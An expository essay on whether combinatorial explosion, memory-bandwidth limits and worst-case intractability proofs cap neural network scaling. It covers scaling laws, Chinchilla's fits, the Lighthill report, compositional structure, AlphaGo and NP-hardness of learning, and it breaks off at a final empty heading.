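# Whether combinatorial explosion and memory-bandwidth limits cap the scaling of neural networks

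## How neural networks are scaled and what would count as a cap

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Scaling one means making it bigger, training it on more data and spending more computation on the training. The large language models of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic owe much of their ability to scaling, but some researchers argue that scaling must reach a limit. Some of them point to combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. Others point out that computers can do arithmetic much faster than they can fetch the numbers for it. Another worry is that very large networks become too slow to run or too unstable to train. These arguments reach different conclusions, and judging them requires knowing what grows when a network scales, what resources that growth requires, and what kind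 of limit someone means by a cap.

### Parameters, tokens and the cost of training

The network's adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights. A language model takes in text cut into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training starts from random parameters. The training program runs a batch of text through the network, scores the predictions, uses calculus to find which way to adjust each parameter to improve the score, and changes them all slightly in those directions. This process is called gradient descent, and a large run repeats it many thousands of times.

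The score is the loss, or prediction error. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives a plain example: show the model "I really like", look up the probability it gave to the true next word, "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average of that number over all the tokens. Complete confidence in the right token scores 0, and a probability of one half scores 0.69. (Some companies publish the same quantity under the name log-perplexity.)

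Learning to predict text in this way is called pretraining. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers to problems. Running the finished model is called inference. During inference, the parameters stay fixed and the model normally generates one token at a time.

The cost of all this has a simple rule, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived by counting operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP (floating-point operations). The backward pass, where the calculus happens, costs about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

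$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The rule is for dense models, in which every token uses every parameter; in a mixture of experts each token uses only a fraction of them. It also leaves out a cost that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. The approximation is good anyway. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in more detail for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times the rule's figure.

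Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many developers used in 2024, performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the usual 16-bit precision. At that rate, a single H100 would need almost 19 years to train Chinchilla.

Inference skips the backward pass and takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 140 billion FLOP per token for Chinchilla. A smaller model takes less compute every time it is used. For that reason, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers often train small models on far more than the 20 or so tokens per parameter that would give the lowest loss for the training budget.

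### What a small exponent means

Kaplan and colleagues trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell as a power law of computation, so multiplying the computation by a given factor always cut the loss by the same percentage. The exponent was about 0.050, which means that ten times the computation cut the loss by about 11%, since 10 to the power −0.05 is 0.89. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computation.

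That law cannot hold forever, because it heads for zero loss and text is not perfectly predictable. After the words "my sister's name is", no amount of computation makes the next token certain. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve had to flatten before zero, though they saw no sign of it in their data. The usual form today has a floor built in, as in the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026):

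$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

L∞ is the irreducible term, the error that would remain for a perfect predictor, and only the rest shrinks with scale. Hoffmann and colleagues split the shrinking part in two, one term for a network that is too small and one for too little data, and fitted the result to more than 400 training runs. Their constants were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph, found a clearly better fit, and traced the trouble mainly to rounding and to a fitting program that had stopped too early. Their corrected version has the form

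$$L = L_\infty + a\,N^{-p} + b\,D^{-q}$$

where the floor L∞ is 1.8172, the term for model size has a = 482.01 and p = 0.3478, and the term for data has b = 2085.43 and q = 0.3658.

Starting from Chinchilla and growing parameters and tokens in equal proportion, the formula gives:

| Training computation | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Part above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
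| 10 times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.046 |

So ten times the computation lowers the total loss by under 3% and the reducible part of it by a third. People can cite the 3% as evidence that scaling is finished or the one-third reduction as evidence that it is going well, but neither figure measures what new tasks the model can do.

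The lower rows of the table are illustrative and would be a poor basis for a forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested formulas of this type on runs larger than those used for the fit, and the predictions got worse as the gap in computation widened. The floor is also uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69 and Besiroglu and colleagues at 1.82, from overlapping data, and the difference is most of the 0.157 by which Chinchilla could supposedly still improve. Leaving the floor out doesn't solve the problem, because in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) doing so changed the fitted exponent for one family of models by nearly a factor of two.

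A scaling law also describes only one training recipe. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved the models as much as 12 times more computation would have, and better model designs as much as 3.7 times more. Improvements like these shift the whole curve, and a scaling law fitted to the old recipe does not account for them.

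### Classical hardware

"Classical" hardware means conventional digital computers, as opposed to quantum or brain-like ones. Their processors are separate from their memory, so a processor has to fetch each parameter before using it. An AI chip has a small, very fast memory on the processor itself. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor hold far more data but deliver it more slowly. The network to other chips is slower still. Whether the processor has to wait for data depends on how many operations it performs per byte fetched, which is called arithmetic intensity.

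Large models need many chips at once, for memory as well as speed. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, and a standard H100 holds 80. In a 2024 study of whether scaling could continue to 2030, the research institute Epoch AI reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, using 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At peak speed those chips could have done about 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, so their utilisation was near 40%. Much of the unused capacity was lost while chips waited for memory and for other chips.

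### Polynomial and exponential growth

Computer scientists sort problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, n. Polynomial growth follows a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth multiplies the work by a fixed factor each time n goes up by one. The last column of the table below assumes a machine that does 10¹⁵ steps per second.

| n | n² | n³ | 2ⁿ | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
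|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 | a trillionth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 1 second |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 million years |
| 200 | 40,000 | 8,000,000 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 5 × 10³⁷ years |

Faster machines hardly help when running time grows exponentially. With a tenfold speed-up, a method that takes n³ steps can go from n = 100 to n = 215 in the same time, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps can go only from 100 to 103.

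Scaling laws are on the polynomial side, though not comfortably. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows how the two exponents in a Chinchilla-type formula combine into one for computation; with the corrected constants it comes to about 0.18. Halving the reducible loss then takes about 49 times the computation, and halving it again takes another factor of 49. That is steep, but the factor stays the same. (The claim that linear progress needs exponential resources concerns scores that rise by equal steps, which is a different measure.)

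### Four things that people call a cap

A *mathematical impossibility* is a theorem that, under stated premises, no system of a certain kind can do a task, however much anyone spends. Establishing one requires a proof and an argument that its premises fit real networks and real tasks. Many failed attempts are not enough, because the next design may succeed. The irreducible term is the nearest example so far. No predictor can beat the entropy of its text on average, although the fitted value of 1.82 is an estimate rather than a proven value.

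An *engineering bottleneck* is a part of the present design that limits the rest. A part is a bottleneck if adding more of it raises throughput and adding more of something else does not. Epoch AI estimated that accumulated delays on modern chip clusters would stop training runs between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. It also listed ways past that point, including different network layouts and shorter communication delays, so the limit applies only while the design stays the same.

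Evidence of a cap would be a well-tuned large run whose loss was clearly above the curve from smaller runs of the same recipe. *Diminishing returns*, meaning that each further unit of computation lowers the loss by less, are not such evidence, because every power law has them from the first run. Checking for a cap requires loss plotted against computation, which companies seldom publish. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This is hard to reconcile with a plateau. But the horizontal axis shows dates, and Raschka wished for training FLOP instead. Without it, the slow years could reflect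 either poor returns or little extra spending on pretraining.

Under a *limit of money or energy*, the method still works and its returns stay predictable, but nobody can or will pay for the next step. Evidence of such a limit comes from budgets, prices and power contracts. Training Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 megawatts of installed power. Epoch AI projected that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts. It judged such a run technically feasible, and treated the willingness to invest hundreds of billions of dollars as a separate question.

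These limits affect one another, which is partly why people confuse them. Idle chips make each FLOP more expensive, so companies stop buying compute sooner. Still, utilisation of 40% does not show how much loss falls per FLOP, and a cancelled data centre does not show what networks can learn. Nor does a proof about the hardest possible inputs determine the slope of a curve measured on ordinary text.

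### Model size, one training run and ability

What the cap limits matters just as much. Around 2021, developers trained most large models on roughly 300 billion tokens and used extra computation to make the models larger. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had a quarter as many, used about the same computation with more than four times the data, and beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. Under the corrected formula, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens could not get below a loss of 1.949, while a balanced run with ten times Chinchilla's computation would reach 1.921. The fixed amount of data therefore capped the gains from size alone, but training larger models on more data could still lower the loss beyond that limit.

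A cap on the loss from one training run also does not determine what a model can do. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show pretraining loss barely changing between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and credits nearly all the progress in that period to later training and the shift to reasoning models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among reasoning models with downloadable weights, a broad index of ability rose about half as fast at constant loss as it did at the frontier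 of those models. Whether the same holds for closed models is uncertain.

*The Transistor Cliff* (Constantin, 2023) blurs all of these distinctions. It noted that memory bandwidth had grown 30-fold in twenty years while arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold. If that pace continued, and developers refused to let the time spent moving data more than double, training computation could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. This is an engineering bottleneck on a single training run. The essay then describes the result as a world that gets "GPT-5 in 2040", which is a claim about ability and requires the further premise that only computation makes models better. Constantin did list possible ways around the bottleneck, including FlashAttention, which tripled training speed on GPT-2 by rearranging the calculation to read memory less often. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in August 2025,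 though the name alone does not show how much computation went into it.

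## Combinatorial explosion and why learning is not exhaustive search

People worried that the number of possibilities would defeat AI long before large language models existed. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded university research in Britain, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field as an outsider. After two months of reading and conversations, he singled out the "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion" as a general cause of twenty-five years of disappointment (*Lighthill Report*, 1973). The number of ways to group the items in a store of knowledge grows explosively as the store gets larger, and he thought this was an obstacle for any system that had to organise a large store for itself.

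Lighthill's examples included theorem provers, which applied the general procedures of mathematical logic to a set of axioms. Combinatorial explosion soon cancelled out any gain in computer power. Speech recognisers could learn from new speakers only with a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. Chess programs had reached the standard of an English county club player, but only because people had written the rule that scored each position. The most admired language program of the day, by Terry Winograd at MIT, held slow conversations about blocks on a table top, and Lighthill expected the explosion to prevent anyone from extending it to a much wider subject. He considered it unrealistic to expect a general system that learned over a large knowledge base before the end of the century, and he was right. His report led British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

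The Council printed several replies in the same volume. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wrote that n alternatives at each of r steps give n^r paths to search. He said that AI researchers had known this for years and had therefore developed heuristics, which are rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing success. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who mostly agreed with Lighthill, gave the example of a heuristic for travelling from Cambridge to Edinburgh, which is to go to London first. In the United States, John McCarthy also objected in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the field had recognised the problem from the beginning.

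Lighthill's answer was that people supplied the heuristics, so the intelligence was theirs and the computer contributed only speed and reliability. Sutherland thought it was scientifically valuable to learn how to use heuristics, whoever supplied them, but he conceded that nobody could yet see how to make a program create its own. The disagreement therefore depended on whether a machine could learn heuristics, which neither side could settle in 1973.

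### Three different explosions

People who apply Lighthill's argument to neural networks may have any of three quantities in mind.

One combinatorial explosion is in the number of possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion sequences of three tokens, about 90 times the number of tokens in Chinchilla's training data. Almost any paragraph a user types is therefore new to the model. A second explosion is in the number of possible networks. A billion parameters of 16 bits each can take 2^(16 billion) settings, and training has to end up at a good one. A third is in the number of possible action sequences in planning, which is Sutherland's n^r.

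All three numbers are correct, and no computer will ever check that many possibilities one by one. But a large number of possibilities is an obstacle only to a method that has to check them all, and each of the three cases has a different way to avoid that.

### Inputs and the curse of dimensionality

Suppose an input consists of d numbers. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784. A grid that covers the possible inputs with 10 points per axis needs 10^d points, which is 1,000 for d = 3 and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for d = 100. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this kind of growth the curse of dimensionality.

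A learner doesn't need an example at every grid point if the function is smooth, because it can fill in the gaps from nearby examples. But in high dimensions, hardly any examples are nearby. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* that in d dimensions, the typical distance from a new input to the closest of D training examples shrinks only as D^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes 2^d times the data, or about 10³⁰ times for d = 100.

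Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, give the exact version for network size. Take functions of n variables with m continuous derivatives, where a larger m means a smoother function. To approximate any such function to within an error ε, a shallow network (one with a single hidden layer) needs a number of units of order

$$N = O\left(\varepsilon^{-n/m}\right)$$

With m = 2, halving the error takes twice as many units for a function of 2 variables, 1,024 times as many for 20 variables, and about 10¹⁵ times as many for 100. If we can assume only that the function is smooth, no other reasonable method does better.

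This is a mathematical impossibility, but it assumes that the function could be any smooth function. Whether this impossibility limits real networks depends on whether recognising a face or continuing a sentence is like computing an arbitrary smooth function of thousands of variables.

### Counting the possible networks

The explosion in the number of possible networks is much less serious than it seems, at least for the amount of data needed for learning. A standard result of learning theory with a short proof shows why.

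Let H be a finite set of candidate networks, and call a candidate bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A bad candidate gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε. It gets m independent examples right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Even if every candidate is bad, the chance that at least one of them passes all m examples is no more than |H| e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of candidates. Requiring this chance to be at most δ gives

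$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With that much data, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that any candidate that fits all the examples will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same source.

The number of candidates enters the formula only through its logarithm. For a billion 16-bit parameters, |H| is 2^(1.6 × 10¹⁰) and its natural logarithm is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰. An error rate of ε = 0.1 then needs about 1.1 × 10¹¹ examples, or 110 per parameter. Setting δ to one in a million adds only 138 examples. Doubling the number of parameters squares the number of possible networks but only doubles the data needed. If no candidate fits perfectly, as with unpredictable text, a similar bound has 2ε² in place of ε. The requirement rises to about 5.5 × 10¹¹ examples but is still linear in the size of the network. Both figures suffice in every case, and a real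 network may need far fewer examples.

The bound helps only if H contains a good network. A billion parameters would be far too few to approximate an arbitrary smooth function of a hundred variables, so the curse of dimensionality still applies here. The bound also assumes that someone has found the candidate that fits. Gradient descent usually finds one without testing candidates one at a time, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find a good network in the worst case.

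This leaves the question of why networks of practical size can represent the functions people care about. Researchers have two main answers, both based on the idea that these functions are far from arbitrary.

### Data with few real dimensions

A photograph may have a million pixels, but almost every combination of pixel values looks like static. Photographs of one face differ mainly in a few ways, such as angle, lighting and expression. The number of independent ways the data vary is their intrinsic dimension, and the surface they occupy within the space of all possible images is the data manifold.

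Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derived a scaling law from this idea. Suppose that a network cuts a d-dimensional manifold into small cubes of side s and fits a separate linear function in each. It needs about N = s^(−d) cubes, and therefore about that many parameters. A linear fit to a smooth function is off by an amount proportional to s², and the usual loss functions grow as the square of that error, or s⁴. Writing s in terms of N gives

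$$L(N) \propto N^{-4/d}$$

The curse of dimensionality still applies, but d is now the intrinsic dimension instead of the number of pixels. Halving the loss takes four times as many parameters when d = 8, and would take about 34 million times as many when d = 100.

They tested the formula by training "student" networks to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. They estimated d separately, from the distances between neighbouring patterns of activity inside the trained students. The estimate was close to 4/α, where α is the measured scaling exponent. The formula also worked well for simple networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to the amount of training data and again found a good match with teacher networks, but described the relationship on standard image datasets as "less clear".

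The match is poor for language. Kaplan's early exponent of 0.076 for model size implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 in GPT-2. Their theory allows this, because the exponent can exceed 4/d when the function being learned has special structure. But the gap is wider with a better estimate of the exponent. Kaplan's fit had no floor, while the corrected Chinchilla formula has one and gives an exponent of 0.348, which implies a dimension of under 12. The measurement of d is also reliable only up to about 20. Low intrinsic dimension may partly explain why language models work, but it doesn't predict how fast they improve.

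In one of their experiments, the teacher added a function of three inputs to a separate function of six others. The data had about nine dimensions, yet the students improved as fast as if there were only six, apparently because they had learned the two parts separately.

### Functions built from small parts

The other answer takes this further. Poggio and colleagues considered functions that are hierarchies of smaller ones, for example

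$$f(a,b,c,d) = g\big(p(a,b),\;q(c,d)\big)$$

This function has four inputs, but each of its three parts, p, q and g, has only two. A function of n inputs built up in pairs like this has n − 1 parts. A deep network with the same layout can learn each part in its own group of units, and needs a total of order

$$N = O\left((n-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/m}\right)$$

The number of inputs is no longer in the exponent. Ignoring constants, with eight inputs, m = 1 and an error of 0.1, a shallow network needs 100 million units to approximate a generic function, while the deep network needs 700. The same paper proves that the saving comes from the small number of inputs to each part. The saving doesn't require the parts to be copies of one another, as they are in convolutional networks for images.

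Poggio and colleagues admitted that they could not explain why real problems should have such a structure. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) offer a general reason in *Position*. They call a function compositionally sparse if it breaks down into polynomially many parts, each with at most some small constant number of inputs. They prove that every function computable in polynomial time has this property by translating the computation into a circuit of polynomially many logic gates, each with only a few inputs. A deep network of polynomial size can therefore approximate anything that a conventional computer can compute efficiently.

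*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) gives a counterexample from physics in which a mass pulled by many others follows a path that does not reduce to a few functions of a few inputs each. This is a fair objection to the looser statement that a *few* parts are enough, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows a polynomial number of parts. A simulation of the same masses adds up forces between pairs of bodies over many small time steps, and each calculation has only a few inputs.

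The theorem is too broad to explain learning, because it also applies to the scrambling functions used in cryptography, which nobody expects a network to learn from examples. Compositional structure explains how a network of reasonable size can represent the right function, but something else must explain how training finds it.

Danhofer and colleagues think exposure to intermediate steps is part of the explanation. If the training data include examples of each small part, learning the whole becomes a series of easy problems, and human writing contains many worked steps. They cite research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as evidence that language models do combine parts. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers could trace an internal representation of Texas on the way to the answer, Austin.

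### A test on real language

Until recently, neither account could predict from the properties of the text alone how fast a language model would improve. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) does this for small models.

Their theory uses two measurements. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens falls as the distance n between them grows, which is roughly as n^(−β). The second is how quickly uncertainty about the next token approaches its floor as the context length n grows, which is roughly as n^(−γ).

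A training set of D tokens is a finite sample, so its statistics contain random noise of about 1/√D. A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the correlation at that distance is stronger than the noise. Setting n^(−β) equal to D^(−1/2) gives the longest usable context, n*, and putting this into the uncertainty law gives the loss:

$$n^* \propto D^{1/(2\beta)}, \qquad L - L_\infty \propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

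On TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which predicts an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. They then trained GPT-2-style networks from scratch on different amounts of each dataset. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the margins of error, and they had not adjusted the theory to fit the learning curves.

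With a vocabulary of 50,000, going from 10 to 20 tokens of context multiplies the number of possible contexts by about 10⁴⁷. On TinyStories, doubling the usable context took only about 3.4 times the data, since 2^(2β) is 2^1.76. A program that counted how often each context occurred would face this combinatorial explosion, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to face it too. The deep networks evidently learned differently. Once they had enough data to detect a correlation at some distance, they quickly learned to use the whole context up to that distance.

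The longest usable context in these experiments was a few tens of tokens, whereas commercial models read 100,000 or more tokens at once and train on trillions. The corrected Chinchilla formula, which is based on much larger runs, has a data exponent of about 0.37, twice the prediction for TinyStories and 2.6 times the prediction for the Wikipedia articles. The exponent may differ between bodies of text, or the mechanism may change with scale.

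### Go and the explosion in planning

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points. A player typically has around 250 legal moves, and a game between experts lasts about 150 turns, so Sutherland's formula gives 250¹⁵⁰, or about 10³⁶⁰, possible games. Making a computer a billion times faster would let it search fewer than four moves further ahead by brute force.

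Chess programs of Lighthill's time dealt with combinatorial explosion by searching a few moves deep and scoring the resulting positions with a handwritten rule. McCarthy added that choosing which moves to examine mattered even more than the scoring. Neither approach worked well for Go, because people could not write down what makes a Go position good.

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned both skills. One neural network gave a probability to each possible move, so the search could concentrate on a few. Another estimated the chance of winning from a given position, so the search didn't need to continue to the end of the game. The first version began by imitating human experts, but AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, started with only the rules and random play. It played against itself, running 1,600 simulated continuations before each move. Training then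 adjusted its network to predict the moves the search had preferred and the results of the games, which improved later searches. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

A program had thus created its own heuristics, something Sutherland could not see how to achieve in 1972. The number of possible games had not changed, but the program could now evaluate a new position by its resemblance to positions it had already seen.

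It did not find perfect play and did not need to. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Finding the exact answer is a standard example of combinatorial explosion, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the optimal length. Much of the difficulty in such problems lies in removing the last fraction of a per cent of error.

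But Go is a favourable case. The rules are exact, it is always clear who won, and a computer can play millions of practice games at very little expense. Planning a business or a clinical trial has none of these advantages, so success at Go doesn't show that learned judgement will work as well there.

### Where the explosion remains

Learning can shorten a search only if earlier guesses help improve later ones. When searching for the 128-bit key of a sound cipher, they don't help, because a guess with 127 correct bits looks no better than a random one. Trying every key at 10¹⁵ per second would take about 10¹⁶ years. This limit applies to people as well as neural networks, so neither a larger network nor a cleverer person would help.

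Less extreme problems differ in how much a partial solution reduces the error. Danhofer and colleagues describe "staircase" functions, in which each complicated term shares inputs with a simpler one. A network can learn the simple term first and build on it, and a form of gradient descent provably learns such functions in polynomial time. Learning is far slower when the complicated term has no simpler one to build on.

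Rare combinations are a more practical difficulty. If five independent features each occur in one example out of a hundred, all five occur together in one out of ten billion. The world has so many features that any training set, however large, will lack most of their combinations. This is the core of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's argument in *Breaking news* that scaling will never produce general intelligence. He argues that neural networks generalise poorly outside the region around their training examples and that "there will always be outliers".

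The post responded to a preprint on models that handle both images and text. According to a passage that a reader quotes in the comments, such models "require exponentially more data to achieve linear improvements" on tasks they weren't specifically trained for. If each tenfold increase in data added five percentage points of accuracy, for example, going from 60% to 90% would take a million times as much data. With returns diminishing this severely, further improvement could become too expensive long before accuracy stopped rising.

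Marcus is right that data will never cover every combination, but his conclusion also assumes that networks cannot handle a new combination by putting together parts they already know. He allows that they generalise to some degree, and the Dallas example and the experiment with the two-part teacher both show networks learning parts and combining them. One of his illustrations is also out of date. He described driverless cars as "still just demos", but Waymo now carries paying passengers in several American cities without a driver.

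However, models that solve short puzzles can fail on longer ones with the same rules, which should not happen if they had fully learned the parts. No one knows how many worked steps the training data must include to keep the amount of data needed from growing exponentially with the number of parts. Danhofer and colleagues, who are on the optimistic side, list this as an open question.

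## Proofs that learning is intractable in the worst case

Whether everyday tasks break down into learnable parts is an open question, but there are discouraging theorems about arbitrary tasks. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have proved that, under standard assumptions, training even a three-node network can be intractable and no efficient method can learn certain simple rules. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) announced a proof that building human-like AI by machine learning is also intractable. If that proof holds, it is the strictest kind of cap, a mathematical impossibility, so the assumptions behind each of these theorems need checking.

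### NP-hardness and the worst case

Suppose a host must seat n guests at two tables. The guests belong to various committees, and no committee may sit entirely at one table. The host can check a proposed seating quickly by going through the committees one at a time. Finding one that works looks much harder. 100 guests can be seated in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, far too many to try one by one.

The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems, like the seating problem, where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The class P consists of the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it. The seating problem, which mathematicians call set splitting, is among the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. A problem with this property is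 NP-hard, and it is NP-complete if it is also in NP.

To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, one finds a reduction, a fast procedure that translates every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one with the same answer. A fast solver for the new problem would then give a fast solver for the known one. Translating the new problem into the known one would not show that the new one is hard.

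NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method solves *every* seating problem, but a particular dinner may be easy. For example, if each committee has exactly two members, the host can avoid search by seating one guest, putting that guest's fellow members at the other table, putting their fellow members back at the first table, and continuing until everyone has a seat or a contradiction appears. The general problem becomes NP-complete again once committees can have three members.

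### Training a three-node network

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest at MIT turned the seating problem into a problem about neural networks. Their network has n inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds reproduces all the labels in a given list of examples.

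The reduction is short if the output unit gives 1 only when both hidden units do. Assign one input to each guest and ask the network to fit these examples:

- with every input at 0, the label is 1;
- with only one guest's input at 1, the label is 0;
- with the inputs of one whole committee at 1 and the rest at 0, the label is 1.

Suppose some network fits all the examples. On each single-guest example, at least one hidden unit outputs 0, and the guest sits at that unit's table. If a whole committee sat at the same table, each member's weight would be at or below that unit's threshold. The all-zero example forces the threshold to be negative, so the committee's total weight would also be at or below it, and the unit would output 0 on an example whose label is 1. This is a contradiction, so the seating is legal. Conversely, a legal seating gives working weights. Each unit has weight −1 for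 guests at its own table, n for everyone else, and a threshold of −½. A few additional examples extend the proof to other output units.

The theorem assumes that the network has exactly two hidden units, that it must fit every example perfectly, and that the examples can be anything. Without the limit on hidden units, fitting the examples is easy. A single unit can recognise one pattern of zeros and ones if it has weight +1 where the pattern has a 1, weight −1 where it has a 0, and a threshold 0.5 below the number of ones. A network can fit the whole list without any search by using one such unit for each example labelled 1 and an output unit that responds to any of them. Blum and Rivest described a network that is hard to train until one switches to a more powerful representation.

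### Learning to break a code

In a theorem published in 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that extra units cannot make every learning task tractable if public-key ciphers such as RSA are secure. Anyone can encrypt a message with such a cipher, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore encrypt as many random messages as they like and record one bit of each original, which gives them error-free training data for predicting that bit from the encrypted message. Kearns and Valiant arranged the inputs so that a small, shallow network with the private key built into its weights could predict the bit. But any method that efficiently learned to predict it even slightly better than a coin flip would break the cipher, so no such method exists if the cipher is secure.

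Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, explains how the two kinds of theorem differ. Blum and Rivest's theorem covers only proper learning, where the learner's output must have a prescribed form. Hardness results based on cryptography also cover improper learning, where the learner may output any polynomial-time program, including a far larger network.

Proofs based on cryptography assume more than P ≠ NP, because a secure cipher needs *typical* instances to be hard and P ≠ NP guarantees only that some are. Theorists would like to derive the hardness of improper learning from P ≠ NP alone, but one common type of reduction cannot do it unless the "polynomial hierarchy" collapses, which most of them consider very unlikely. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) say the general difficulty arises because statistical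 problems are average-case by nature, while the standard assumptions are about worst cases.

### Parity and gradient descent

A parity function outputs whether a secret subset of its n input bits contains an odd number of ones. It is easy to learn because Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, recovers the subset from little more than n random examples in about n³ steps.

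Gradient descent fails at this, and in 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah showed why. With squared error, the gradient depends on the secret only through the correlation between the labels and the network's sensitivity to each parameter. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and nothing can correlate strongly with many of them at once. The squared correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to a fixed total at most, which leaves very little for each:

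$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{gradient}) \le \frac{G^2}{2^n}$$

The variance is over the choice of secret, and G measures the overall size of the network's sensitivities. For n = 100, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is about 10⁻¹⁵ of G. The 16-bit formats common in training keep only two or three significant digits, and a finite batch of examples adds noise much larger than this part of the gradient. Gradient descent therefore moves in practically the same direction whatever the secret is, and a larger network doesn't change this.

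The proof requires uniformly random inputs and a secret that could be any subset of the input bits. The problem is manageable if the learner knows that the subset has only three bits. It is also easy if the training data include the running parity after each bit, because each step then depends on just two bits. The failure is limited to one learning method on one kind of data, but the 2024 theorem also uses parity.

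### Why large networks train anyway

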